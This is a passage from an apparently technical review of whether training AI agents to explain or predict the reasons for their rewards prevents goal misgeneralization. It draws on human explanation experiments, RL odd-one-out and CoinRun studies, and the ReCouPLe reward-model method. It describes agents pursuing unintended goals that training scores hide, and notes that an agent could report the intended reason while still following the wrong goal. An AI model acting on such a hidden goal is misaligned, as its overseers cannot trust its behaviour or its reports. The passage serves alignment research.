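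That second kind of explanation needs an incorrect answer to explain, and in confounded training, following the proxy never produces one. A designer could invent a case, such as "an agent that reached the wall and missed the coin would have earned nothing". But only a designer who knows the intended goal can say what the reward would have been, so the explanation would be a supplied reason.

### How large and how reliable is the benefit?

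Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 69 comparisons between learners who were prompted to explain and learners who were not. On average, the prompted learners scored 0.55 standard deviations higher (Hedges' *g*). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical prompted learner did better than about 71% of the unprompted ones. The researchers also note that prompted explanations may match the gaps in a learner's knowledge less closely than spontaneous ones.

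Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin (2017) were more cautious after a meta-analysis of mathematics learning. They found small to moderate gains from explaining on tests given right afterwards, but little evidence of gains in ordinary classrooms or on delayed tests.

Part of the benefit may also come from extra time. In most studies, both groups work through the same number of problems, so the group that explains spends longer overall. McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012), in *Is Self-Explanation Worth the Time?*, added a group that spent the extra time on more practice problems. Explaining clearly beat the usual comparison group, but its advantage over extra practice was modest and appeared on only some measures.

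Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 92 people the same 60 minutes to learn calculus. One group solved problems without explaining, another chose explanations from a menu, and a third wrote explanations and received feedback on them from a language model. All three groups improved, and their scores on the final test did not differ significantly. On transfer problems where the right response was "not enough information", the third group wrote better explanations than the first group, by 11.9 percentage points, but was not reliably better at choosing that response.

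The findings on transfer are more encouraging, and transfer matters most here because goal misgeneralization appears in new situations. Rittle-Johnson (2006) taught children aged 8 to 11 about mathematical equivalence, the idea that both sides of an equals sign must have the same value. Some children were taught a correct procedure and others had to invent one, and half of each group also explained answers. Explaining helped children solve unfamiliar kinds of problems whether or not they had received instruction, and the benefit was still there two weeks later. It did not improve their scores on a separate test of conceptual understanding, so the children applied a correct procedure more widely and adapted it to problems where it didn't work by rote, apparently without a measurably better grasp of the principle.

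Explaining may help even when learners don't use their own words. Aleven and Koedinger had students justify each step of a problem by picking a principle from a menu in a computer tutor. These students did better on transfer problems than students who only solved the problems. The menu supplied part of the explanation, though, because whoever wrote it had already narrowed down the options.

### Which rule do explainers choose?

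These classroom studies measure whether people learn a rule that a teacher already considers correct. Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo used made-up robots to study how explaining affects the choice between competing rules.

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, showed 150 people pictures of eight alien robots, four of them "glorps" and four "drents". Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so body shape was an easy rule that worked for six of the eight robots. A less obvious rule worked for all eight. Each robot's feet had a different shape, but the glorps' feet were all pointed at the bottom and the drents' were all flat. Given 50 seconds per robot, half the participants explained why it might belong to its category and the other half described it. All the participants then sorted new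 robots and reported what they thought distinguished glorps from drents.

| Reported basis for sorting | Explained (75 people) | Described (75 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Feet, which fitted all eight robots | 26 | 6 |
| Body, which fitted six of eight | 14 | 40 |
| Other | 35 | 29 |

The describers mentioned the robots' feet more often than the explainers did, but as "triangles" or "squares", whereas the explainers were more likely to use general words such as "pointy". The describers were also better at recognizing robots they had seen before, at least those that fitted the body rule. Explaining therefore shifted attention from individual details to what the robots had in common, but didn't improve every kind of learning.

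In a second experiment, each participant explained or thought aloud about only two robots, with a sheet showing all eight still at hand. Among those who explained, 22 of 60 found the foot rule when their two robots fitted the body rule, and 26 of 60 found it when their robots were the two exceptions. Only 8 of 60 found it in each think-aloud group, whether the robots they talked about fitted the body rule or were exceptions.

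Williams and Lombrozo account for this with what they call subsumptive constraints. Explaining a fact means showing that it is an instance of a general pattern, as "germs cause illness" explains one person's cold. A pattern with fewer exceptions makes a better explanation. People who have to explain something therefore search for such patterns, and they are less willing to accept one that doesn't fit two of the robots.

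The training data already ruled out the body rule, since it gave the wrong category for two of the eight robots. The body and foot rules are therefore a poor match for the proxy and the intended goal in confounded training. The equivalent in CoinRun would be putting the coin away from the wall in a quarter of the training levels. The experiment is good evidence that explaining helps people notice exceptions and find a rule that covers them, but a learner in confounded training has no exceptions to notice.

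### When several rules fit equally well

*Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning* (Williams and Lombrozo, 2013) studied a situation closer to goal misgeneralization. In three of its four experiments, at least two rules fitted every example. The exception was Experiment 3, where one rule had weaker support by design.

In the first experiment, 407 students studied eight robots for two minutes. Every robot in one category had pointed feet and a shorter left antenna, and every robot in the other had flat feet and a shorter right antenna. Half the students saw the categories labelled with the meaningless names "Glorp" and "Drent". The rest saw the labels "Outdoor" and "Indoor", which make the feet seem relevant because different feet might suit different ground. Half the students in each group had to explain the categories, and the others studied as they liked. The researchers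 then tested which features each student relied on by showing them new robots whose feet matched one category and whose antennae matched the other.

| Basis for sorting new robots | Meaningless names, free study | Meaningless names, explained | Meaningful names, free study | Meaningful names, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feet | 36% | 32% | 30% | 61% |
| Antennae | 21% | 60% | 16% | 30% |
| Resemblance to a robot already seen | 42% | 7% | 50% | 7% |

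With meaningful names, explaining doubled the share of students who used the feet, from 30% to 61%, but it also nearly doubled the share who used the antennae, from 16% to 30%. Both increases came from students who would otherwise have sorted robots by resemblance. Among students who used one of the two rules, 65% chose the feet after free study and 67% after explaining, so the increase in students using the feet is weak evidence that explaining helps a learner choose the more sensible of two rules that fit equally well.

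That comparison matters because a CoinRun agent in confounded training already follows a rule. Explaining would help if it shifted the odds between "coin" and "end of level", but in this experiment, with meaningful names, it hardly shifted the odds between feet and antennae.

It does show that explaining made the names matter. Among explainers who used a rule, 35% chose the feet when the names were meaningless and 67% when they were meaningful. Among participants who didn't explain, the names made almost no difference (63% and 65%). Explainers drew on what they knew about outdoor and indoor surfaces, while non-explainers mostly ignored it. With meaningless names, explainers still settled on a rule, usually the antennae.

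Explainers might simply have put in more effort, so in the second experiment, with 554 people online, the comparison group wrote down their thoughts while studying. The two groups wrote about the same amount (18.1 words per response for explainers, 19.5 for the others) and mentioned the category names about as often. People who explained and were given meaningful category names again discovered the foot rule most often.

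In both experiments, however, people who had found one of the fully reliable rules were less likely to notice any other rule if they had been explaining. This is a serious drawback for confounded training, where the most useful thing a learner could do is notice that two goals fit. The methods of Lee and colleagues and of Armstrong and colleagues depend on keeping rival hypotheses until a person can choose between them, and a learner that stops at the first satisfying explanation would have no alternatives to ask about. Asking for every rule that fits might avoid this problem, but Williams and Lombrozo did not test such a prompt.

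The third experiment tested how far prior knowledge can outweigh evidence. The researchers made both patterns easy to see, but on two of the eight robots they hid the feature needed for the pattern that matched the names behind boxes marked "unknown". That pattern was therefore visible in only six robots, while its rival was visible in all eight. Most of the 543 participants noticed both patterns and knew how many robots each applied to. Even so, explainers given meaningful names used the less well-supported pattern more than any other group. This is sensible if the names are a good guide to what matters, but otherwise explaining has moved people away from the better-supported rule.

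The fourth experiment is the most informative about the choice between goals. Each of its 682 participants saw two robots, one from each category, with all features visible. Feet and antennae fitted the categories equally well, so there was little to discover. Some people saw the robots named "Outdoor" and "Indoor", while others saw the same robots named "Receiver" and "Transmitter", which makes the antennae seem relevant. On a six-point scale where higher scores mean more reliance on the feet, people who wrote down their thoughts averaged 4.6 with the first pair of names and 4.2 with the second. People who explained averaged 4.6 and 3.9. The names changed the rule people took from identical examples, and explaining made this effect larger.

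Some participants also read that the robots' makers had assigned the categories by flipping a coin when each robot left the factory, so the names gave no information about the robots' features. Among them, explaining no longer increased reliance on the features that matched the names. Reading about the coin flip changed explainers' sorting by 0.58 standard deviations, compared with only 0.24 for people who wrote down their thoughts. But when asked separately how common each feature was, explainers who had read about the coin flip still gave higher ratings to the features that matched the names.

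The sentence about the coin flip is the closest thing in these experiments to a supplied reason, because it comes from someone who knows how the labels arose and contains information that people couldn't work out from the examples. People who had to explain the categories used it more. This suggests that supplied and self-generated reasons could work well together, because explaining would make the learner apply the information supplied. But the benefit of explaining was small. When nobody mentioned a coin flip, explaining increased reliance on the features that matched the names by only a quarter of a standard deviation.

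### When explaining makes learning worse

If explaining makes people look for broad patterns, it should impair learning when those patterns are unreliable. *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) tested this prediction with 240 people who learned to sort ten vehicles into two categories, "Dax" and "Kez". Participants could succeed by memorizing each vehicle's unique colour. There was also a pattern in which one category had features suited to cold climates and the other had features suited to warm ones. This pattern always held for half the participants, but for the rest it failed for two of the ten vehicles in every round. After each guess, participants saw the correct category, then either explained it or said aloud whatever they were thinking. They continued until they had sorted all ten vehicles correctly or completed fifteen rounds.

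When the pattern was misleading, 52% of the explainers never reached a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the pattern was reliable, explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Later tests with single features explain the failure, because explainers knew more about the climate features and less about the colours, even though only the colours were completely reliable.

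In a second experiment, about people instead of vehicles, 164 participants learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity, from details such as a photograph, name, age and personality trait. Age and personality each predicted giving either perfectly or with two exceptions. When there were exceptions, explainers made more errors than the comparison group, and they did significantly worse on the exceptions themselves. They were still doing worse on them in the fifth and last round, after the correct answer had appeared on screen four times.

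In the charity experiment, the researchers told the comparison group that they would have to explain each person's behaviour later, because a request for an explanation may itself suggest that there is a pattern to find. Both groups therefore had the same reason to expect a pattern, but only one was producing explanations during learning. *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2011) reports an earlier version, based on its first 188 participants, that used the same comparison with a single pattern based on extraversion. Explaining again increased errors when the pattern was misleading, although the harm faded over the four rounds. The researchers suggest that the same tendency could help stereotypes form. Someone who tries to explain why Anna gives to charity, rather than just remembering that she does, is more likely to attribute it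 to her being a woman or an extravert.

Prior beliefs can have a similar effect in children. Williams and Lombrozo mention experiments by Walker and colleagues with five-year-olds. Children who had to explain what they saw were less likely than the others to favour a pattern that fitted every observation but conflicted with what they already believed.

Explainers dropped the body rule for the robots because of two exceptions, but kept the climate rule for the vehicles despite two exceptions. The results differ because the robots had another general rule with no exceptions, while the vehicles had only a list of colours. The robot task is the better comparison for CoinRun with a few misplaced coins, because "reach the coin" is a short general rule that covers every level. The vehicle task is more like training an assistant to help with nearly everything except a scattered set of requests that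 have little in common. A learner that favours broad explanations may conclude that it should always help, even if its feedback includes the exceptions.

### From people to models

Some of these results depend as much on the structure of the problem as on human psychology. When several rules fit the examples, a student or a network has to rely on prior knowledge to choose among them. A CoinRun agent that starts with a random network is roughly like the students who saw only "Glorp" and "Drent". Explaining led most of those students to a rule, but nothing ensured that it was the right one. A language model, with its knowledge of games, is closer to the students who saw "Outdoor" and "Indoor".

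The human experiments offer only an analogy for how training would affect a network. People look for broad patterns when they explain because they have a sense of what makes an explanation good. Training a network to output explanations adjusts its parameters until the output matches a target or earns a reward, and the human experiments give no evidence that this process would favour patterns with few exceptions. The scale is also very different. The robot experiments lasted minutes and used two to eight examples, while Nait El Barj and Sautory's maze mouse trained for 75 million steps.

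The largest gap between these experiments and goal misgeneralization is that finding a rule is different from adopting a goal. The participants were already trying to answer correctly, so once they found a rule they had a reason to use it. Explaining changed what they believed about robots, rows of objects or equations, but not what they were trying to do. In goal misgeneralization, the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. It could learn to report that the coin earned the points and still run for the wall, and experiments on people who want to give the right answer cannot establish how likely that is.

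## What happened when reinforcement learning agents were trained to predict why they were rewarded?

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained reinforcement learning agents to predict explanations of their surroundings and their rewards. In one experiment, three goals earned the same rewards, and the explanations mentioned only one of them. The researchers then put the agents in rooms where each goal required a different choice, and the agents followed the goal from the explanations more than 85% of the time. Because the experiment measured what the agents did, it bears on whether explaining can change a learner's goal, which the experiments on people left open.

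The researchers use "explanation" to mean text that connects the situation and the agent's behaviour to the structure of the task. For an agent that has just turned on an oven, "turning on the oven heats it up, to prepare for baking" is an explanation, but "the oven is silver" is not, unless the colour matters for the task.

### The odd-one-out task

The agent enters a room with four objects and earns a reward of 1 for choosing the one that is unique in some respect. For example, one object might be green and the other three purple. The other features come in pairs, so two objects are pentagons and two are triangles, and two are striped and two are plain. The agent therefore has to consider all four objects. If it saw only two pentagons and a triangle, the triangle would look like the odd one out.

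In the 2D version, the agent moves around a small grid and chooses an object by walking onto it. The objects vary in colour, shape, texture and position. In the 3D version, the objects vary in size instead of shape. The agent sees the room from its own viewpoint and often has to remember objects that are out of view.

During training, a program that knows the rule writes two kinds of explanation. When the agent is next to an object but has not yet chosen, a *property explanation* names the object's relevant features: "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". A *reward explanation* comes after the choice. If the choice was correct, the explanation might read "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". After a wrong choice, it lists every feature the object shares with others.

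At the end of training, agents that learned to predict both kinds of explanation chose correctly in 91.3% of 2D episodes and 92.7% of 3D episodes. Agents that learned without explanations chose correctly in 61.9% and 29.5%, where random choice would give 25%. In 2D, the agents without explanations mastered the episodes in which position was the relevant feature, partly learned the ones about colour, and made little progress with shape or texture. So they had the same preference for easy features that Langosco and colleagues proposed as a cause of goal misgeneralization.

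### How predicting an explanation can change a policy

A visual encoder in the agent's network first turns the image into a list of numbers. A memory then combines these numbers with what the agent saw earlier and the last reward it received. The memory's output, a vector *h*, goes to several small networks called heads. The policy head turns *h* into an action, the value head turns it into an estimate of future reward, and the explanation head turns it into a sentence.

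The agent never receives the explanation as input. The explanation head assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary at each position in the sentence, and training compares these probabilities with the correct words $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ by means of the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}=-\sum_k \log p(w_k\mid h)$$

If the correct word is "striped" and the head gives it a probability of 0.25, that word adds 1.39 to the loss. If the head gives it 0.9, the word adds only 0.11. Leaving aside an image-reconstruction term that the researchers used in the 2D tasks, the agent minimizes

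$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. The explanation loss is an auxiliary loss, meaning an extra training objective added to the main one. The researchers chose its weight λ so that the two terms would be of similar size early in training, which meant 0.033 in most experiments.

The heads share the encoder and the memory. If φ stands for the parameters of these shared parts, each training step changes them according to

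$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}=\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$$

The explanation loss doesn't specify which action to take, and it doesn't update the policy head's own parameters, because they have no effect on the sentence. It can influence behaviour only by changing *h*, the features the policy head uses.

### The confounded experiment

In the confounded version of the 2D task, three of the four objects have the same colour, shape and texture, and the target differs from them in all three features. An agent can therefore earn full reward by looking for the unique colour, shape or texture, or any mixture of them.

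In the deconfounded test, one object has a unique colour, another a unique shape, a third a unique texture, and the fourth no unique feature. The researchers trained some agents without explanations and others with explanations that mentioned only one feature. The table gives the share of test choices that followed each feature.

| Feature | Agents without explanations | Agents with explanations about that feature |
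|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

Without explanations, the agents tended to follow colour, the easiest of the three features. Explanations about texture raised the share of choices that followed texture by about 71 percentage points, although the rewards were the same in all conditions.

A simplified calculation shows how an auxiliary loss could have this effect. Suppose the policy head gives each object a score, and that the shared network signals a unique colour with strength *c* and a unique shape with strength *s*. The target's score in training is

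$$w_c\,c+w_s\,s$$

where $w_c$ and $w_s$ are weights that the policy head has to learn. Since both signals are always present on the target, each step of gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to *c* and *s*. If the weights start at zero, they end up as $w_c=kc$ and $w_s=ks$ for some number *k*. In the test, an object with only a unique colour then scores $kc^2$, and an object with only a unique shape scores $ks^2$.

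If colour starts as the stronger signal, with *c* = 3 and *s* = 1, the uniquely coloured object scores 9*k* and the uniquely shaped one scores *k*, so the agent chooses the uniquely coloured object. If predicting sentences about shape raises *s* to 6 before the policy head learns its weights, the scores become 9*k* for colour and 36*k* for shape, so the agent chooses the uniquely shaped object. Both agents would have earned full reward in training.

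Real networks aren't linear, and their features keep changing while the policy learns. But the order of events in the calculation fits what Lampinen and colleagues observed in the basic 2D tasks, where the explanation loss fell steeply well before the agents mastered the task. On this account, the explanation changes which feature is easiest to use, and the policy comes to rely on that feature because of the usual preference for easy features.

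### Does the text have to be about the reward?

The calculation would come out the same if the sentences only described shapes and never mentioned reward. The confounded experiment can't rule out that learning to describe shapes was enough, because the property explanations and the reward explanations both named the single chosen feature. An agent in the shape condition had to predict the shape of each object it approached, as well as the reason its choice was correct.

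A better control would use property explanations that mention all three features and reward explanations that mention only one. If the agents still followed the feature in the reward explanations, the effect would have to come from the stated reason.

The researchers did test property explanations and reward explanations separately in tasks without confounding. In the 2D task, agents learned with either kind alone, though more slowly than with both. In the 3D task, property explanations alone worked about as well as both kinds together, and reward explanations alone helped less, probably because describing an object when encountering it helps the agent remember it. In a harder task where agents had to discover the rule by experiment, property explanations alone did not help, but reward explanations alone produced some learning. These comparisons used only two training runs for each kind of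 explanation alone.

Other variations narrow down what the agents needed:

- **Explanations as input.** Agents that received the explanations as input, without having to predict them, did no better than agents without explanations. Supplying them as input to agents that also had to predict them made the prediction task less useful, presumably because an agent could copy the text without working out anything about the objects.
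- **Irrelevant explanations.** Sentences drawn at random from all possible explanations gave no benefit in any task. The improvement therefore didn't come merely from having a second thing to predict.
- **Explanations unrelated to the agent's behaviour.** In another condition, the text was true of something in the room but had nothing to do with what the agent was doing. This slowed learning a lot in the basic task and prevented it entirely in the experimentation task.
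- **Other ways to teach the features.** For half of its episodes, one agent practised finding an object with a named property, such as "red". This didn't noticeably speed up its learning of the odd-one-out task. Reconstructing the whole image, which provides far more information than a sentence, was neither necessary nor sufficient.

The practice result is a problem for the simplest form of the calculation, because an agent that can find red objects on request must have some feature for red, yet it gained little. The timing of the text may matter as well as its content, since the agent receives an explanation while it is dealing with the object. The researchers didn't repeat these variations in the confounded task, so it is unclear which of them would have changed the agents' goal.

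### Agents that learn to experiment

An agent that can change the objects could find out for itself which of three confounded features matters. Lampinen and colleagues gave agents this ability in four-trial episodes. In each episode, only one feature, such as shape, matters, and the agent can't observe which one.

In the first three trials, no object is unique. The agent has a "magic wand" that it can use once per trial to change one object's colour, shape or texture. If it makes an object unique in shape, chooses it and gets a reward of 1, it has learned that uniqueness in shape is rewarded. In the fourth trial, the agent has no wand and chooses among three objects that are each unique in a different way, with a reward of 10 for the right choice.

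The training explanations identified the relevant feature, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares". Agents that learned to predict them chose correctly in 96.9% of the easier episodes and 90.5% of the harder ones, while agents without explanations stayed at about 24% in both. In the harder episodes, the objects start out in matching pairs, so changing one object leaves its former partner as the unique one.

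These agents had learned a general method for resolving ambiguity about the goal, and they could apply it in a new episode without any explanation there. But the method depends on receiving correct rewards during the episode. A deployed agent with a misgeneralized goal often gets no such rewards. Shah and colleagues' agent also kept following an "anti-expert" even though it could observe its penalties.

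### Agents that learn only by imitation

Predicting explanations also affected the choices of agents that learned without reward. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the confounded experiment with agents that learned by copying an expert program. The expert always went to the object that was unique in all three features, so its actions were as ambiguous as the rewards had been. The agents again had to predict explanations about a single feature, and in the deconfounded test they consistently chose the object that was unique in that feature.

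This result is relevant to language models because developers often fine-tune them on demonstrations, which is also a form of imitation. It also shows that the effect of explanations doesn't depend on a particular reinforcement learning algorithm, although the environment, the explanations and much of the agent's design were unchanged.

In the same paper, Lampinen and colleagues turned the wand experiments into text for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The prompt contained four complete example episodes, in which the feature that mattered was always one of two, such as colour or shape. The model then had to handle a new episode in which a third feature mattered. It could do so only if the prompt included explanations or written-out reasoning. In the new episode, the model wrote its own explanations after seeing which of its experiments had earned a reward.

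Chinchilla, which could already understand the sentences, benefited from reading explanations in its prompt, while the 2022 agents gained nothing from explanations as input. However, the prompt experiment did not test confounded training, because the rewards in each new episode revealed which feature mattered.

### What the explanations contributed

The explanations used to train these agents were all supplied to them, so the method's success is not evidence that self-generated explanations would help. The conditional independence argument gives grounds to expect that self-generated explanations would not favour the intended feature.

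The experiment also does not define either colour or shape as the correct feature to follow. A designer who wanted the agents to follow colour would count the shape agents, which followed shape in 87.5% of choices, as failures. The method can instil an unintended goal as effectively as an intended one, and the training scores would not reveal it. The risk of instilling an unintended goal grows if the stated reasons are false.

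The percentages are rough because each condition had only three training runs, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the main effect. Agents followed shape in 24.2% of choices without explanations (standard deviation between runs: 7.6 points) and in 87.5% with them (standard deviation: 2.9 points). Three runs are too few to establish how often training would go wrong if someone repeated it hundreds of times. Even the successful agents made about one choice in seven that didn't follow the explained shape or texture.

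The agents knew no language when training began. "Triangle" was at first only one of many possible outputs, and they learned what it referred to through many repetitions. Unlike a person who already knows what the words mean, they could not learn from a single explanation. The explanations were, in effect, extra labels written in English. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that predictions in a form other than language would probably work too, if they picked out the same features of the task.

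### Earlier and later attempts

An earlier study, *Learning from Explanations and Demonstrations* (Tulli, Wallkötter and colleagues, 2020), found no clear benefit from explanations. An agent learned a two-player arithmetic game against an opponent that could explain its moves. Each explanation gave the reward for the opponent's move and the difference in reward for up to three alternatives. The researchers expected an agent given both explanations and demonstrations to learn fastest, but it did not. However, the agent given explanations without demonstrations needed the fewest examples to win most of its games.

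This null result is weak evidence about predicting reasons. The agent used the reward differences as additional training examples, not as something to predict. It also stored its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each move in each position, so it had no shared features that learning an explanation could change. The game also had no confounded goals.

The closest recent extension is STRAT, described in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026). It adds a text-predicting head to agents in 60 grid-world tasks and uses the same kind of combined loss. A program writes the text, which gives the agent's position, goal, current subgoal, what it is carrying, and whether its last action brought it closer to success. The agent never receives this text as input.

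Over ten runs per configuration, the method beat ordinary training in all the medium-difficulty tasks and in 40% of the hard ones. It made no difference in the easiest tasks, which both methods solved, or in the hardest, which neither solved. When the researchers kept only the sentences about the goal and subgoal, the benefit disappeared in the tasks they examined. Agents did well when they had to predict only their position and the effect of their last action.

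That seems to count against the idea that naming the goal is what helps, but the goal sentence may never have changed during a run. Nasir and colleagues report learning curves for individual tasks, and if each run covered one task, a head could learn to output the same sentence every time without extracting anything from the image. The study also measured how well agents learned their tasks and had no deconfounded test, so it can't show whether the text changed which goal they learned.

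Other work is consistent with the idea that an auxiliary loss helps only when its target contains something the agent would otherwise miss. In *Learning to Model the World with Language* (2023), training some agents to reconstruct their current images and text did not meaningfully change performance. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes agents whose rewards depended on a hidden state they had to track. Predicting this state added almost nothing in simple tasks, where the reward was enough to teach it, and helped more where ordinary training struggled. In one of the harder tasks, agents received an extra observation that revealed part of the state. Also training them to predict that observation raised their average out-of-distribution reward from 0.61 to 0.80, though results varied considerably between runs.

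Explanations can also enter training without the agent predicting them. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) uses a large AI model's explanation of an outcome to decide which earlier events should receive credit for the reward. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained teams of agents to describe what they observed, such as the direction of nearby prey. These agents outperformed teams that had to invent their own signals, but their descriptions gave no reasons for rewards. Other researchers have moved to language and reward models. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses critiques, and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses reasons for human preferences.

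### The missing test on CoinRun

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a study of an agent trained on CoinRun or a similar game to predict why it was rewarded, then tested with the coin moved. Recent work on such games has used other remedies, including choosing training levels based on regret and letting agents ask for help. The 2022 result therefore comes from one research group working on one family of tasks, and the only replication is that group's own follow-up.

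The method might not carry over because of how the odd-one-out task was designed. Whenever one of the target's features was unique, the others were too, but their values varied from one episode to the next. The target could be a red triangle in one room and a red square in another, so the explanation head could not infer colour from shape and needed information about colour to predict the word "red".

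CoinRun has one kind of coin and one place to find it, so the explanation "you earned ten points by touching the coin" would be the same after every success. An explanation head could learn to produce that sentence whenever the agent reached the end wall. Learning to output the word "coin" at the right moments therefore does not guarantee that the agent develops a feature that tracks the coin, at least while the coin and the wall always appear together. The agent that Trinh and colleagues studied seemed to have no representation of the coin, and it could perhaps have learned the sentence without acquiring one.

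A designer could avoid this problem by giving the coin a random colour in each level and having the explanation name that colour, as in "you earned ten points by touching the blue coin". The coin would stay next to the wall, so the rewards would be just as confounded as before. But the head would have to use information from the coin to get the colour right, which would make the experiment much more like the odd-one-out task.

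The timing of the explanations may also matter. In the 2022 experiments, the agents learned to predict explanations while their policies were still forming. Brown and Young found that when a maze agent trained on a second object that shared a feature with the first, it came to value the new object's other feature much less than it would have without the overlap. An agent that already runs to the wall successfully may likewise be unlikely to start valuing the coin, even if later training gives it a good representation of coins. Comparing agents that predict explanations from the first step with agents that begin after learning to run right would show how much the effect depends on starting early.

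## Do written reasons stop models from relying on the wrong feature?

Developers often train AI systems with rewards from a second network, called a reward model, and that network can learn the wrong feature too. An annotator looks at two pieces of behaviour, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each a score *r*, and the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

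$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotator's choices as likely as possible. Each choice provides at most one bit of information and doesn't show which difference between A and B mattered to the annotator.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison, one box is large and red and the other is small and blue, and the annotator prefers the large one. A reward model that scores boxes by redness gets all these comparisons right, but it will score the wrong box higher when the large one is blue and the small one is red. Goal misgeneralization in the reward model would then give an agent trained on its scores a faulty reward, for picking up red boxes.

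The paper's remedy, a method called ReCouPLe, attaches a short supplied reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger".

### How ReCouPLe uses a reason

A language encoder turns the description of the task into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A second network, the trajectory encoder, turns the robot's behaviour τ into a vector φ(τ) of the same length. Training changes only the trajectory encoder. The reward is the inner product of two of these vectors, meaning that the model multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results:

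$$r(\tau)=\phi(\tau)^\top\theta$$

ReCouPLe then splits φ(τ) into a part that points along the reason and a part orthogonal to it, meaning at right angles:

$$\phi_\parallel(\tau)=\frac{\phi(\tau)^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp(\tau)=\phi(\tau)-\phi_\parallel(\tau)$$

The reward splits in the same way, into $r_\parallel=\phi_\parallel^\top\theta$ and $r_\perp=\phi_\perp^\top\theta$. Training minimizes

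$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}}+\lambda_{\text{eq}}\bigl(r_\perp(A)-r_\perp(B)\bigr)^2+\lambda_{\text{ratio}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ratio}}$$

The first term is the ordinary preference loss, calculated from $r_\parallel$ alone, so the part of the reward along the reason has to account for the annotator's choice. The second term penalizes any difference between A and B in the rest of the reward. The third keeps $r_\parallel$ from becoming the whole reward.

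Suppose ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6), and the encoder currently outputs (1, 3) when the robot picks up a large red cube and (0, 0) when it picks up a small blue one. The total rewards are 2.6 and 0. An ordinary reward model would already give the annotator's choice a probability of 0.93, so training would change it little. ReCouPLe counts only the 0.8 that lies along the reason, which gives a probability of 0.69, and adds a penalty based on 1.8² = 3.24, the squared difference in the remaining reward. Training therefore moves whatever distinguishes the two cubes into the direction of the reason.

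### The test with swapped colours

The researchers simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the "pick" task and always blue in the "place" task. Each task had 1,000 comparisons, all with the reason "the cube is larger". The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model gave the higher reward to the right behaviour. Guessing would score 0.5.

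| Reward model | Pick, colours swapped | Place, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Both tasks, no reasons | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Both tasks, simple auxiliary loss for the reason | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Both tasks, ReCouPLe | 0.82 | 0.94 |

With the original colours, all of these models scored at least 0.94, so an ordinary validation test would not have revealed the difference.

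ReCouPLe still scored 0.78 on pick and 0.94 on place when only 25% of comparisons had reasons. Replacing the single sentence with 16 paraphrases raised the pick score to 0.87. When the number of comparisons rose to 2,000 per task, ReCouPLe still outscored a model without reasons on pick, 0.91 to 0.69.

In another version, the models received camera images instead of a list of each cube's size, colour and position. Models trained without reasons scored 0.17 on pick after the colour swap, which means they usually preferred the cube with the familiar colour. ReCouPLe scored 0.71.

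The advantage was less consistent when the researchers trained on four tasks using the lists. ReCouPLe scored 0.77 on pick, compared with 0.71 for a model trained without reasons, but did slightly worse on a cube-pulling task (0.86 against 0.91). All these figures are averages over three runs.

The results also depend on how strictly the method applies the reason. A looser variant, which requires only that the part along the reason outweigh the rest, scored 0.63 on pick, barely better than using no reasons. But it beat the strict variant in a test where floor colour was the misleading feature and the reasons varied between comparisons. This is probably because two pieces of behaviour can differ in several ways that matter, and the strict variant penalizes all but the one the annotator mentioned.

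### Why adding reasons helped so little

The simple auxiliary loss in the table gives each trajectory a second score, $\phi(\tau)^\top\psi$, and trains the model to make this score higher for the preferred behaviour. It raised accuracy on pick only from 0.60 to 0.62, whereas an auxiliary loss in the odd-one-out experiments by Lampinen and colleagues raised the share of choices that followed shape from 24% to 88%.

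The two losses have different targets. The odd-one-out agents had to predict words such as "triangle", which they could not infer from an object's colour. In the cube experiment, the target is only for the preferred behaviour to score higher, information the preference label already provides. Within the pick task, a model can satisfy the auxiliary loss perfectly by scoring redness.

The auxiliary loss also places no limit on the other features. Even if the encoder learns to represent size along ψ, the final reward can still include colour from another direction. ReCouPLe's second term is meant to prevent this. When the researchers removed that term, average accuracy with swapped colours fell from 0.87 to 0.73. Models trained with the simple loss or without reasons averaged 0.71 on the same two tasks. Removing the third term as well made no further difference. Almost all of the benefit therefore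 came from stopping other features from deciding the preference.

It is less clear how much the word "larger" contributed. Substituting the formula for $\phi_\parallel$ into the reward gives

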